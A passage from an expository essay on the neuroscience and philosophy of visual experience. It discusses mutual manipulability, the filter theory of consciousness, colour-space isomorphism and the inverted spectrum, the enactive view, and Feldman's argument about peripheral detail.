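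The results count against a mind that can see without the brain. If Jonathan I.'s mind had stored colours independently of his brain, it would be odd that he could not even dream of them. But dualists have seldom believed in such a mind. Descartes thought that sensation and imagination depend on the body, and that only pure understanding belongs to the mind alone.

Philosophers of neuroscience have a more careful way to get from dependence to constitution. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed the mutual-manipulability criterion to explain how researchers decide what counts as a component of a mechanism. A part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part can change the activity *and* changing the activity can change the part. The heart shows why he needs both conditions. If someone's heart stops, she soon stops seeing, but her heart works the same way whether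 she sees blue or green. So the heart keeps vision going without being part of how it works. The colour region meets both conditions, because a current there changed what the patient saw, and changing what the patient looked at changed the recording.

The criterion works well for separating the colour region from the heart, but less well against a dualist, because two distinct things can also change each other. A heater warms a room, and the warmth of the room switches the heater off, but neither consists in the other. An interactionist thinks that brain and experience are related in roughly this way. Craver rules out such cases by requiring that the candidate already be a *part* of the thing in question. But the physicalist and the interactionist disagree about whether brain activity is part of a visual experience or a separate cause of it.

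It is also hard to test whether experience affects the brain, because nobody has changed an experience directly and then looked at what the brain did. A researcher can change what someone sees by showing her another picture or asking her to imagine one, but both methods reach her through her eyes or ears and so change her brain first. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter made this point more generally in 2016, arguing that if an activity is made up of its parts, nobody can change it without changing some of them, so the clean test that Craver's criterion seems to require is impossible. A physicalist can accept this, since it follows from constitution. An epiphenomenalist can accept the experimental results too, because the change in the brain explains everything the researcher records. To predict anything different, an interactionist would have to say where and when an experience acts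 on the brain.

### The brain as a transmitter

William James thought the evidence from brain damage left room for a more radical alternative, that the brain transmits consciousness rather than producing it. In his lecture *Human Immortality* (1898), he granted that thought is a function of the brain, but distinguished two kinds of function. A kettle produces steam, whereas coloured glass lets through some of the light that reaches it and so determines the colour on the wall behind it. James argued that scientists observe only that consciousness changes when the brain changes, which would be true whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it.

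Christof Koch, who with Crick began the modern search for neural correlates, has recently moved towards a view of this sort. The Bial Foundation's *Consciousness* (2026), an announcement of his April talk in Porto, says he argues for reconsidering idealism (reality is at bottom mental) and panpsychism (experience is found throughout nature). Öz (2026), in *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?*, writes that on this view the brain is a "filter or shaper" of experience. Öz adds that Koch does not dispute that injury, anaesthesia and electrical stimulation can alter or abolish awareness.

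Koch explains the idea in a September interview with Beshara Magazine, *Christof Koch* (2026). He compares a cosmic consciousness to an ocean and each person's mind to a whirlpool in it, which lasts for a lifetime and then dissolves. He credits the picture to Arthur Schopenhauer and the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup. He was moved largely by an experience in which his sense of self disappeared and he felt one with everything. He admits that he could be deluding himself and that he still has to reconcile the experience with the rest of what he knows. He also says that the search for neural correlates does not depend on whether one is a physicalist, a dualist or an idealist.

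If the brain were literally a filter, damaging it should sometimes make experience richer, just as scratching a sheet of red glass lets through more light, and that light is white. But losing V1 leaves a blank or something close to it, and losing the colour region leaves grey. Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which some people who lose their sight begin to see vivid patterns and faces, looks more favourable to the filter view. But in 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues scanned people with the syndrome and found that activity rose in the colour region when they hallucinated colour. Visual cortex that has lost its usual input can become more active, so the extra experience comes with extra activity.

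Someone who holds the transmission view can say that each region lets through its own part of experience, with each point in V1 letting through one point in the scene and the colour region letting through colour. This fits the selective losses, but only because the theorist used patients' losses to decide what each region lets through. The idea of a filter gives no reason to look for colour on the underside of the occipital lobe.

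Stimulation is harder for the transmission view to explain. If the blue-purple that the patient saw when the current was applied came from outside the brain, the larger consciousness must already contain a blue-purple spot for that part of the scene. It must also contain a distorted version of Parvizi's face, and olo, a colour people could see only with a laser. Koch suggests instead that the cosmic consciousness may be very simple and unstructured. In that case it supplies only the fact that there is experience at all, and the brain gives the experience its shape. This is easier to believe, but then the brain produces every difference between seeing red and seeing green, and the transmission view has to copy the neural account of those differences case by case.

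James could reply that those who think the brain produces experience also learn from patients which activity goes with which experience. That is partly fair, but the neural account lets researchers predict some cases from others. They can use the map in V1 to estimate where a phosphene will appear, and Fong's group used the known sensitivities of the cones to predict that olo should lie outside the normal range of colors. A defender of transmission can use these predictions too, but they come from facts about the eye and brain and would be the same if there were no consciousness beyond the brain.

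To support the view that the brain transmits experience over the view that it produces it, someone would need to find an experience whose content the person's brain activity at the time could not account for. The Bial Foundation's announcement mentions near-death experiences, mystical states and terminal lucidity (an unexpected return of clarity shortly before death). People describe near-death experiences only after they recover, so it is hard to establish whether the experience happened while the brain was inactive or while it was failing or coming back.

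## Whether neural structure can account for the way things look

Studies using lesions and electrodes link brain activity to experience one case at a time. For example, a current at one site makes a patient see blue-purple. A more ambitious explanation starts from the relations among experiences. Orange looks more like red than blue does, and it seems to lie between red and yellow. If the brain's responses to these hues are related in the same way, that might explain why orange looks the way it does.

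The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed in 1920 that experiences and brain processes share a structure. Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, describe a more modest version that most neuroscientists accept, the isomorphism constraint. It requires anyone who explains an experience by brain activity to be able to match features of the experience one to one with features of the activity. Otherwise the two are only correlated. The activity need not be laid out like the scene, so if the left side looks brighter, the cells responsible don't have to lie to the left of the others.

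### Comparing two maps of colour

Suppose a viewer rates how different red, orange and yellow look from one another, from 0 to 10, and a scanner measures the response to each hue at two spots in each of two visual areas. In this invented example, the responses in area A are 1 and 1 for red, 4 and 1 for orange, and 4 and 5 for yellow. If we plot each pair of numbers as a point on a graph, we can use Pythagoras's theorem to find the distance between points. The distance from red to yellow is √(3² + 4²) = 5. In area B, the responses are 1 and 1 for red, 9 and 7 for orange, and 1 and 7 for yellow.

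| Pair of hues | Viewer's rating of the difference | Distance in area A | Distance in area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Orange and yellow | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Red and yellow | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The hues lie further apart in area B, so a computer program could name the hue more reliably from B's signals. But in area B red is closer to yellow than to orange, although it looks more like orange. The distances match the viewer's ranking of the pairs only in area A. With three pairs, a match could easily happen by chance, so researchers use more hues. For example, eight hues give 28 pairs.

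In *Decoding and reconstructing color from responses in human visual cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) scanned people who were looking at different colours and reduced each pattern of activity to the few numbers that captured most of the variation. A program identified the colour most accurately from V1. But the colours fell in the order in which people perceive them only in V4 and the neighbouring area VO1, where similar colours produced the most similar responses. They concluded that the brain transforms its representation of colour between V1 and V4.

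Later work found similar geometry by other methods. Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, recorded from cells in and around V4 in monkeys. The distances between the cells' responses to different hues correlated with the perceived distances between those hues. In 2021 Isabelle Rosenthal and colleagues did a similar study in people using magnetoencephalography. The Conversation's *Is the red I see the same as the red you see?* explains that light green and dark green produced fairly similar patterns, while yellow and brown produced quite different ones. A brown surface sends the eye much the same mixture of wavelengths as a yellow one, only less of it, so the two pairs are alike in that respect, but the brain's responses followed how the colours look. These relations were much the same from person to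 person.

That study used the names people give colours to judge how similar two colours look, so the patterns could partly reflect the names. The National Eye Institute's *The Geometry of the Neural Representation of Color* notes that the researchers also had to correct a processing error in the original report.

If the match between neural structure and the way things look holds up, it explains more than a list of neural correlates would, because it accounts for why orange looks closer to red than to blue.

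### Turning the map over

Hues can be arranged in a circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. Reflecting the circle about the line from yellow to blue swaps red with green and orange with yellowish green, but keeps every distance between hues the same. If the circle captured all the relations among colours, the neural map would fit two people equally well even if roses looked to one of them the way leaves look to the other. The structure would determine how the hues relate to each other, but not which colour experience has which position in the circle.

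Locke described the inverted spectrum in the seventeenth century. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, illustrates the difficulty with a tomato and fresh grass. Two people with inverted experiences would both call the tomato red, so we could not discover the inversion by asking them.

Human colour space, however, is less symmetrical than a circle. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer worked out which colour swaps would go unnoticed. The most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, so swapping yellow with blue would be detectable unless black and white were swapped too. That left three candidates: swapping red with green, swapping yellow with blue and black with white, or making all three swaps at once.

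Other irregularities also count against these candidates. Darkened orange looks brown, which seems a different colour, whereas darkened yellowish green looks olive, which still seems a kind of green. A person with red and green exchanged would see olive where we see brown, and might wonder why we treat brown as a colour in its own right. Hues also change at different rates around the colour circle. In *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding*, Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical responses over the back of the head while people looked at patterns that varied only in hue. The same step around a colour circle based on cone signals produced a stronger response near yellow than elsewhere, and people also judged the difference to be greater there. So part of the asymmetry in how colours look is already present in early visual cortex.

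The asymmetries in our colour space make it unlikely that someone's colours could be swapped without anyone being able to tell. But the inverted spectrum argument against structural explanation requires only a possible creature with a symmetrical colour space. If that creature's colours could be swapped while the structure stayed the same, structure alone does not determine how they look. Palmer thought that behaviour could reveal how a person's experiences relate to one another, but not the qualities of the experiences themselves.

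### Matching one group's colours to another's

Most comparisons of colour judgements assume that your red corresponds to mine, which is the question at issue. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) avoided this assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. They collected online ratings of how different pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind. The ratings from a group of 128 people gave a map of 93 points, one for each colour. A program then tried to align one group's map with another's using only the distances within each map, without colour labels. It searched for the matching in which each point had the same relations to its neighbours as its partner had. The program could therefore have matched the first group's red to the second group's green if that had been the best fit.

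Across 20 pairs of groups with typical vision, the program's best match for a colour was the same colour 51 per cent of the time on average, against about 1 per cent by chance. The right colour was among the top five matches 94 per cent of the time. The program matched colour-blind groups with each other about as well. When it compared typical with colour-blind groups, it found the right colour only 3.8 per cent of the time, although the two sets of ratings were broadly similar (a correlation of 0.66 in the pair of groups examined closely). Reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map, and that difference was probably enough to disrupt the matching.

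This is good evidence that our colour space is lopsided, since on a symmetrical map a mirror-image match would have fitted as well as the right one. It is weaker evidence about any one person. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers compared only group averages, which would hide a rare person whose colours were inverted. They estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. In 1996 the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out that, on one genetic model, about 14 men in 10,000 have the pigments of their long- and middle-wavelength cones exchanged. Red things might look green to them, though nobody knows whether such men exist.

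Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They had previously found that a computer program trained on text could generate colour similarities that fit the human map, but they do not conclude that the program sees colours. Allen thinks some coverage of the study went too far. He argues that if your red differed from mine, all your other colours could differ too, in a way that kept the relations among them the same.

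There is also some doubt about what the ratings measure. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers led by Yusuke Moriguchi used the same kind of task to compare young children with adults. They concluded that the two groups have similar colour structures, with small developmental differences. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, replied that noisier answers from the younger children could explain the differences, and that it is unclear what such data can show about how colours look. Someone who rates red and pink as alike may be reporting how they look, but may also be relying on what she knows about them.

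### What the dualist thinks is left over

Dualists can accept all of this. Chalmers proposed in 1995 that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of the information a person can use and report, and he regards this match as a psychophysical law. On his view, the neural map explains why orange looks closer to red than to blue, given that there is some quality at each point, but it does not explain why there are any qualities or why there are these and not others.

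Knowing a colour's position among other colours seems to help someone work out how it looks only if they already know how some of the nearby colours look. In 1739, David Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could work out how the missing shade looks from its neighbours. Mary, in her black-and-white room, could know how all the colours are related in more detail than anyone, but this would not obviously tell her how any of them look.

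Structuralists reply that structure leaves nothing about experience unexplained. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other colour experiences, such as being more like orange than like blue. It is hard to imagine red staying exactly as it is while coming to look more like blue than like orange, which suggests that the relations are part of the quality. If the quality consists entirely of these relations, then Allen's two people, whose colours are all supposed to differ while every relation stays the same, have the same colour experiences. Kawakita and colleagues observe that including more relations, such as those between colours and sounds, lets us pin down each experience more closely.

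The mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection to Russell applies here too. Almost any collection with enough members has some set of relations with a given structure, so structure alone tells us little more than how many things there are. Structuralists have to specify which relation they mean. If it is "looks similar to", they have already brought in the way things look. If it is a short distance between firing patterns, a dualist will ask why a short distance should look like anything. The structuralist's best answer is probably that these distances affect behaviour, because an animal confuses colours whose firing patterns are close together and treats them alike. That is a functionalist answer, and a zombie's firing patterns would have the same effects.

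So the neural map helps most with the gap between one colour and another, and hardly at all with the absolute gap.

### Why space looks extended

Colour may be a poor test of structuralism because a single hue seems to have no parts, while space has many. In 2019 Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi used integrated information theory to try to explain why a visual scene, even an empty one, looks spread out.

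Haun and Tononi began with the experience of seeing a clear sky, which contains countless spots, large and small. Some spots overlap, two neighbouring spots can join to make a larger one, and larger spots include smaller ones. Haun and Tononi argued that looking extended consists in these relations. They then simulated a row of simple units, each connected to its neighbours. Neighbouring groups of units constrained the past and future states of overlapping sets of units, and larger groups constrained sets that included those constrained by smaller groups. The relations among these constraints had the same form as the relations among the spots.

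This may explain why grids of neurons at the back of the cortex should matter for seeing. It also predicts that changing the connections in such a grid should make space look warped, even if every neuron kept firing exactly as before. Any theory in which only the firing matters would predict no such change.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already argued in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough flat grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing useful, would be more conscious than a human being. Tononi accepted that a suitable grid would be conscious and suggested that its experience might resemble seeing an empty expanse. Many people consider this a reason to reject the theory, but anyone who identifies experience with a structure has to accept that experience occurs wherever the structure does.

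Signorelli and colleagues object that the theory's defenders identify the essential properties of experience by introspection and reasoning, without a developed method for describing experience or checking the descriptions. If Haun and Tononi have misdescribed how the sky looks, their simulation matches the wrong thing. Signorelli and colleagues also point out that in the theory's latest version, physical things exist only in relation to some consciousness. A physicalist who hoped to explain experience in terms of something more basic could not use the theory to do so.

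Overlap and inclusion may not be specific enough to space either, since stretches of time also overlap and include one another, yet a minute does not look like a line. Tononi's group has proposed that grids whose connections run in one direction account for the flow of time. That proposal adds another structural difference, and a dualist can ask again why the structure should feel like passing time.

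### Whether neurons represent what we see

Noë and Thompson object to a stronger claim, which they call the matching-content doctrine. According to this doctrine, every visual experience has a neural correlate that represents exactly what the experience represents. They attribute this view to Chalmers and find a similar one in Crick and Koch.

They distinguish matching from agreeing. A photograph of birds crossing a blue sky agrees with the sentence "several birds are flying across a blue sky", but the two don't match, because only the photograph shows a particular blue and a particular arrangement of birds. They think the binocular rivalry experiments found only agreement. A cell that fires when a vertical line falls in its receptive field signals a vertical line. A person who sees the line sees it against a background, at some distance and direction from herself, and as part of a scene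 she can explore. If a cat is sitting behind a picket fence, she sees a whole cat, although the slats hide parts of it, because she knows in practice that moving her head would bring those parts into view.

A group of cells might supply what a single cell lacks. Some neuroscientists suggest that cells responding to parts of the same object fire in synchrony and so bind the parts together. Noë and Thompson reply that researchers have found such synchrony in anaesthetised animals, which presumably see nothing. They also think that only a person or an animal has a point of view, and that neurons do not see a line as being over there.

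Chalmers argues that because a person can report what she is conscious of, some system in her brain must represent it to produce the report. Noë and Thompson reply that this treats what is available to the person as if it were available to a part of her. Their objection is fair, but a physicalist can accept that no neuron has a point of view and still hold that a whole brain does, just as water is wet although no single molecule of it is.

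The objection does little to undermine the colour maps. Brouwer and Heeger's account requires the relations among neural responses to follow the relations among colours, which is a kind of agreement. Noë and Thompson themselves accept isomorphism as a rule for explaining the aspects of experience that brain activity can explain, but they deny that brain activity can explain every aspect.

### Seeing as something a person does

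Noë and Thompson therefore suggest that there may be no smallest set of neural events sufficient for an experience. On the enactive view, seeing is an activity a person carries out over time by moving her eyes, head and body, and the objects she explores help make up the experience. Brain activity makes seeing possible but does not by itself constitute it. Similarly, a waltz depends on the dancers' muscles, but nobody would look for the smallest group of muscle fibres whose contraction is sufficient for it.

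When a person's view alternates between a rose and a teacup in binocular rivalry, Noë and Thompson regard this as a single unstable experience, from which nobody can extract the neural correlate of simply seeing a rose. They argue that if the two views were separate states that simply alternated, rivalry should feel like watching a screen switch between two pictures, and they say it feels different. They add that people who see a drawing of a cube flip in depth do not take the drawing itself to be changing. Defenders of neural correlates can answer that any difference in feeling has its own neural difference, and Noë and Thompson mention a scanning study that found frontal and parietal activity specific to rivalry.

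The enactive view also has an account of colour. In 2006 David Philipona and Kevin O'Regan calculated how surfaces change the light that falls on them under different illuminations. Some surfaces change it in an especially simple way, and these tend to be the ones that people across many languages pick as the best examples of red, yellow, green and blue. A structure in the world, rather than in the brain, may therefore explain why those hues stand out. But it does not explain why one of them looks red.

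Dreams are the most familiar difficulty for the view that seeing depends on exploring one's surroundings. A dreamer's eyes are closed and her body is nearly paralysed, yet she seems to see. In 2013 Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues trained programs on brain scans of people looking at pictures, then used the programs to predict, with some success, what the same people reported seeing as they fell asleep. In 2018 Stephen LaBerge and colleagues asked lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, to follow a moving object in the dream. Their eyes moved smoothly, as a waking person's do when following a real object. Eye movements were jerkier when people imagined the object while awake. In this respect, dreaming resembles seeing more than imagining does.

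An enactivist can answer that dreams are less stable and detailed than waking sight, and that mistaking a dream for seeing does not show that the two are alike. Noë and Thompson borrow the second point from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone may take a tree for a person in poor light, though seeing a tree is not exactly like seeing a person. But the enactivist still has to explain what makes up the dream, since the dreamed object is not present.

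Electrical stimulation poses a sharper problem because researchers control what happens. Brindley and Lewin's blind patient saw spots of light produced by the current, and the spots moved when she moved her eyes. When someone looks at a real lamp, moving the eyes shifts its image across the retina, but the lamp seems to stay still. This pattern of change is supposed to help give seeing its visual character. The spots lacked it, but the patient still saw them as light.

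She had been able to see earlier in life, however, and enactivists can say that her brain acquired its role in visual experience through years of looking. Some evidence supports them. In 2006 Ron Kupers and colleagues trained blind people to use a device that turned camera images into patterns of tingling on the tongue. When they then stimulated the visual cortex with magnetic pulses, some participants felt tingling on the tongue. So activity in that part of the brain does not produce visual experience in everyone, and the experience it does produce seems to depend partly on what the person has done and sensed.

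This makes a history of looking a *cause* of present experience, which is a weaker claim than Noë and Thompson want to make. Years of practice also shape a pianist's hands without being part of tonight's performance. If training changed the connections in the visual cortex, a neuroscientist can say that the current connections and activity are enough for the experience. To show otherwise, an enactivist would need two people whose brains are in the same state over the same period but who differ in what they see because only one of them has a rose in front of her.

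## Whether the brain has room for the detail we seem to see

Anyone who explains experience by matching it to neural maps assumes that brain activity has at least as much structure as the experience. In *Mysteries of Visual Experience*, the Berkeley computer scientist Jerome Feldman (2021) denies this for the experience of seeing a wide scene in full detail, which people have whenever they open their eyes. He claims that his argument, first circulated in 2016, proves that a brain of the kind neuroscientists describe could not represent what we experience.

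### Feldman's argument

Feldman begins with a row of letters that has a cross in the middle. The letters to the right of the cross get larger with distance, and those to the left stay small. Someone who covers one eye and looks steadily at the cross from about 30 centimetres away can name the letters on the right much more easily. Sight is sharp only in a patch a degree or so across, which Feldman compares to a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet the rest of the room does not normally look smeared. His reasoning comes to this:

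1. At any moment, we experience a wide scene in fine detail.
2. Representing more detail takes more neurons.
3. No part of the brain has enough neurons to represent a wide scene in fine detail.
4. So our experience is inconsistent with the standard theory of how the brain works.

The standard theory, as he uses the term, is that networks of neurons process information, signal over long distances mainly with spikes, and learn mainly by changing their connections. He supports premise 3 by pointing out that maps of the cortex leave no large area without a known function, and that hundreds of scanning studies would have detected a network big enough to hold such a scene.

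Levine's explanatory gap could remain even if neuroscience contained no mistakes, whereas Feldman alleges a contradiction. He compares it to the one in Rutherford's model of the atom, in which the orbiting electrons should have lost energy and crashed into the nucleus. Physicists had to replace the model, and the contradiction helped bring about quantum theory.

A contradiction of this kind would be a problem for many dualists as well as physicalists. Chalmers's psychophysical laws tie the structure of experience to the information a person can use and report, so detail that the brain did not contain would violate them. Feldman makes a similar point about epiphenomenalism. He recommends the answer "we simply don't know" rather than concluding that the mind is non-physical, and his *Towards a Science of the Mind* (2019) lists "dualism" among the words scientists should avoid. He repeated the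 charge of inconsistency in a peer-reviewed commentary, *Computation, Perception, and Mind* (2022).

### How much cortex a sharp scene would need

Feldman's estimates rest partly on a formula from the vision scientist Stanley Klein for the distance between the points that ganglion cells sample. At E degrees from the centre of gaze, neighbouring points are

s = 0.5 (E + 1)

arcminutes apart, an arcminute being a sixtieth of a degree. Dividing 60 by s gives the number of points along a line one degree long, and squaring that gives the number in a square degree.

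| Distance from the centre of gaze | Spacing in arcminutes | Points per square degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.5 | 14,400 |
| 1 degree | 1 | 3,600 |
| 5 degrees | 3 | 400 |
| 10 degrees | 5.5 | 119 |
| 20 degrees | 10.5 | 33 |

The figure for the centre is realistic, since Kolb, in *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina*, gives 17,500 cones per square degree there.

Suppose the eye sampled everything out to 20 degrees as finely as it samples the centre. The area is π × 20², or about 1,257 square degrees, so it would need 14,400 × 1,257, or about 18 million points. To find how many it actually takes, we can divide the same area into thin rings and add up the points in each:

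∫₀²⁰ (120 / (E + 1))² × 2πE dE = 28,800π × (ln 21 + 1/21 − 1) ≈ 190,000

A uniformly sharp view would therefore need about 95 times as many points. About half of the 190,000 points lie within six degrees of the centre, in less than a tenth of the area. Feldman also mentions that spacing in the cortex doubles after 0.7 degrees rather than 1, and using that figure raises the ratio to about 170.

Feldman's own estimate is only 20 times the area of V1. He reasons that points 20 degrees out are about 20 times as far apart as points at the centre. But the number of points in an area depends on the square of their spacing. Points are 441 times as dense at the centre as at 20 degrees, and averaging over the whole disc gives a factor of 95.

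Feldman's other estimate is 12 times V1. He puts V1's density at about 200,000 cells per square millimetre where it serves the fovea and about 4,000 where it serves points 20 degrees out, a ratio of 50. The foveal part takes up about a quarter of V1, which brings the figure to roughly 12. These appear to be retinal densities. Curcio, Sloan and colleagues (1990), in *Human photoreceptor topography*, counted cones in eight human retinas and found an average peak of 199,000 per square millimetre, and 4,000 is about right for cones 20 degrees out. The source Feldman cites, *Modeling Magnification and Anisotropy in the Primate Foveal Confluence* (Schira, Tyler and colleagues, 2010), models how much cortex each part of the scene gets and reports no cell densities. The fovea's advantage in V1 comes mainly from having more cortex, where cells are packed about as tightly as elsewhere.

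Correcting these mistakes makes the shortage worse. *Topography of ganglion cells in human retina* reports that the share of V1 given to each part of the scene is roughly proportional to the number of ganglion cells serving it. According to Schira and colleagues, the central 12 degrees take up about two thirds of the early visual maps. The central 20 degrees must take up at least that much, so enlarging their share 95 times would require more than 60 areas the size of V1. V1 covers 2 or 3 per cent of the human cortex, so 60 areas of that size would be larger than the entire cortex.

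This calculation assumes that the extra detail would need as much cortex per point as V1 uses. V1 has well over 100 million neurons, or hundreds for every point, because it analyses each part of the scene for tilt, colour, movement and more. A brain area that stored only one value for each of 18 million points could be much smaller. So the calculation rules out processing a wide scene as thoroughly as V1 processes the fovea, but not storing it in a simpler form.

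The shortage of detail also begins in the eye, because the retina does not sample the edges of a scene finely. Even a much larger cortex would receive no fine detail from there until the eyes moved.

### Whether we see the whole scene sharply

Premise 1 could mean that the room seems to the viewer to be full of detail, which nobody disputes, or that her experience contains the detail, so that a small letter at the edge looks to her like one letter in particular. A shortage of neurons matters only on the second reading. Feldman's own row of letters suggests that her experience does not contain the detail. If the small letters on the left looked as sharp to her as they do when she looks straight at them, she should be able to read them, but she can't.

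In 1975 George McConkie and Keith Rayner connected an eye tracker to a computer that displayed text. The computer showed the real letters in a window that moved with the reader's gaze and changed the letters everywhere else. When the window was wide enough, people read at their normal speed. Later studies found that English readers need about four letters to the left of the centre of gaze and fifteen to the right. Dennett once took part in a related experiment, in which words changed while his eyes were moving. He asked the experimenters why they had not turned the machine on, although it was already running.

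Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, did something similar with colour, using virtual-reality headsets that showed real places in colour only around the point where each person was looking. According to Science News Explores' *You don't see as much color as you think*, 160 college students took part. When the researchers removed the colour from 70 per cent of the view, the vast majority never noticed. Almost a third did not notice even when only 5 per cent of the view was in colour. Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?* describes a related study in which people looked at photographs with normal colours only in a small central patch. Three quarters of those looking for faces in the centre missed the change, as did 40 per cent of those who had to say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

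It does not follow that the edges normally look grey. The viewers may have experienced colour more faintly than they suppose, their brains may have supplied the missing colour, or their experience may have changed without their noticing. The brain does use colour from the edges, since *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* reports that removing it affects how long people take to find things and how they move their eyes. But the experiments undermine our confidence that we would know if the edges of our experience lost their richness, and premise 1 rests largely on that confidence.

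*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, May 2026) reports a small experiment on whether memory fills in the colour. Twelve people studied scenes in virtual reality and later turned their heads towards a view that had colour only in the middle. Six of them had just seen the neighbouring part of the same scene, and they noticed the missing colour on a third of trials. The other six had seen only a blank grey image and never noticed. The researchers think that memory supports the impression of a richly coloured world. But if memory had simply filled in the colour, the group with the reminder should have noticed the missing colour less often. The result fits better with memory leading people to expect colour that the view then lacked, though groups of six are too small to establish much.

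In some displays, people do notice that their vision is uneven. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes the honeycomb illusion, which Marco Bertamini and colleagues published in 2016. The display is a regular honeycomb with short barbs at the corners of every cell. People see the barbs only near the centre of gaze, and elsewhere the cells look bare. The barbs seem to disappear as soon as the eyes move on, and looking around does not produce a picture with barbs everywhere. We would expect this from the density of ganglion cells, and it contradicts the claim that we always experience the whole scene in fine detail.

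People also seem to have some idea of how poorly they see at the edges of their vision. In a 2021 experiment by Matteo Toscani, one of the review's authors, and two colleagues, people judged the tilt of two striped patches, one at the centre of gaze and one 30 degrees away, and said which judgement was more likely to be right. The researchers adjusted the contrast so that people did equally well on both, but people trusted the central judgement more. In a later study, people identified a scene as a beach, a desert, a forest or a mountain, and they trusted the edges more than the centre. If the edges looked as sharp as the centre, it would be odd for people to doubt them only on fine details.

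### How the edges get their appearance

Beatson and colleagues argue that the apparent richness of the edges of vision is partly genuine and that the visual system constructs it. Their best evidence is an illusion that Feldman also uses. In *The Uniformity Illusion*, Otten, Pinto and colleagues (2017) showed people a patch of one shape, such as circles, surrounded by other shapes. They asked people to keep their eyes on the centre and click if the whole display came to look the same. In seven experiments, people clicked on 68 per cent of the trials in which nothing changed, often within a few seconds, and on 89 per cent of the trials in which the surrounding shapes changed to match the centre. The illusion worked for shape, tilt, brightness, movement and pattern, and was weaker when the centre and the surroundings differed more.

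Feldman's version is a grid that is regular in the middle and broken towards the edges. After a minute or so of steady looking, it appears regular throughout, and he writes that nothing in the brain as we know it could encode the large grid we then experience. But a regular grid is easy to encode, because it can be fully described by describing a small part and adding that the rest is the same. The viewer also gains no new information about the edges, which she wrongly sees as regular.

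The visual system seems to spread information from the centre of gaze selectively. In a 2017 experiment, people judged the brightness of one part of an object while looking at another part. The part they were judging seemed darker when they looked at a dark part of the object, but not when they looked at an equally dark spot outside it. Prior knowledge also contributes. Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026), in *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, tested the tendency to see familiar objects in their usual colours, which makes a grey banana look slightly yellow. According to Beatson and colleagues, the tendency was stronger 10 degrees from the centre of gaze than at the centre, as expected if the brain relies on prior knowledge when its signals are poor.

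Ruth Rosenholtz's texture tiling model suggests that the visual system divides a scene into patches that grow larger towards the edges. For each patch it would keep statistics, such as how many lines there are at each tilt and which features tend to occur together, and discard the exact arrangement. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli produced images that shared such statistics but differed greatly in their details. People who kept their eyes on the centre could not tell them apart.

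As a rough estimate of the possible saving, suppose each patch is a square half as wide as its distance from the centre of gaze, and that a thousand numbers summarise it, about as many as such models use. Some 75 patches would then cover the area from 1 to 20 degrees, giving 75,000 numbers instead of 18 million points. In real models the patches overlap, which multiplies the total several times but still leaves it far below 18 million.

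Feldman replies that such statistics help explain how people grasp what sort of scene they are seeing, but do not account for all the detail they experience. But the dispute is about whether people do experience that detail. When someone sees a hedge out of the corner of her eye, it looks to her as if there are many leaves. Philosophers have long used the similar example of a speckled hen seen at a glance. The hen looks as if it has many speckles, but it may not look as if it has any exact number of them.

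### Must a representation of detail be detailed?

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett attacked the assumption behind premise 2. He imagined a visitor walking into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Within a second or two the visitor sees that they are all Marilyns, despite having looked directly at only a few. Dennett believed that the visitor's brain identifies a few portraits, finds no sign that the others differ, and concludes that they are all Marilyns, without copying the sharp portraits into an inner picture of the wall. The visitor would probably miss a moustache on a portrait near the edge.

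Dennett made the same point about the blind spot, the part of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no cones. People do not see a hole there. He thought the brain has no need to fill it, because "the absence of representation is not the same as the representation of absence". If no brain process represents a lack of detail at the edges, the scene will not seem to lack detail there.

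Dennett was probably wrong that the brain never fills anything in. In 1995 Peter De Weerd and colleagues recorded from brain cells in monkeys looking at a textured pattern with a blank square in it. People who keep their eyes still see the texture gradually spread over such a square. Over about the time this takes, the monkeys' cells in areas V2 and V3 that respond to the square's location fired faster and faster, as if the texture were there. *Afterimage of perceptually filled-in surface* describes people who stared at a figure in which coloured lines seem to tint the blank space between them. They then saw afterimages of both the lines and the tinted surface, and the strength of the surface's afterimage depended on how strongly they had seen the tint. The experimenters concluded that the cortex contains a representation of the surface.

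The evidence that the brain fills in fine detail is weaker. Looking at tilted lines for some time makes other lines seem tilted the opposite way, and in 2018 Marta Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues used this after-effect to test the uniformity illusion. When the illusion changed the apparent tilt of lines at the edge of vision, the after-effect still followed their real tilt. The illusion had apparently not reached the cells in early visual cortex that signal the tilt of each line. In a 2026 study by Otten and colleagues, the illusion did leave after-effects of colour and size. So the brain may sometimes fill in a surface, but that can take little processing, because an even colour needs no fine sampling.

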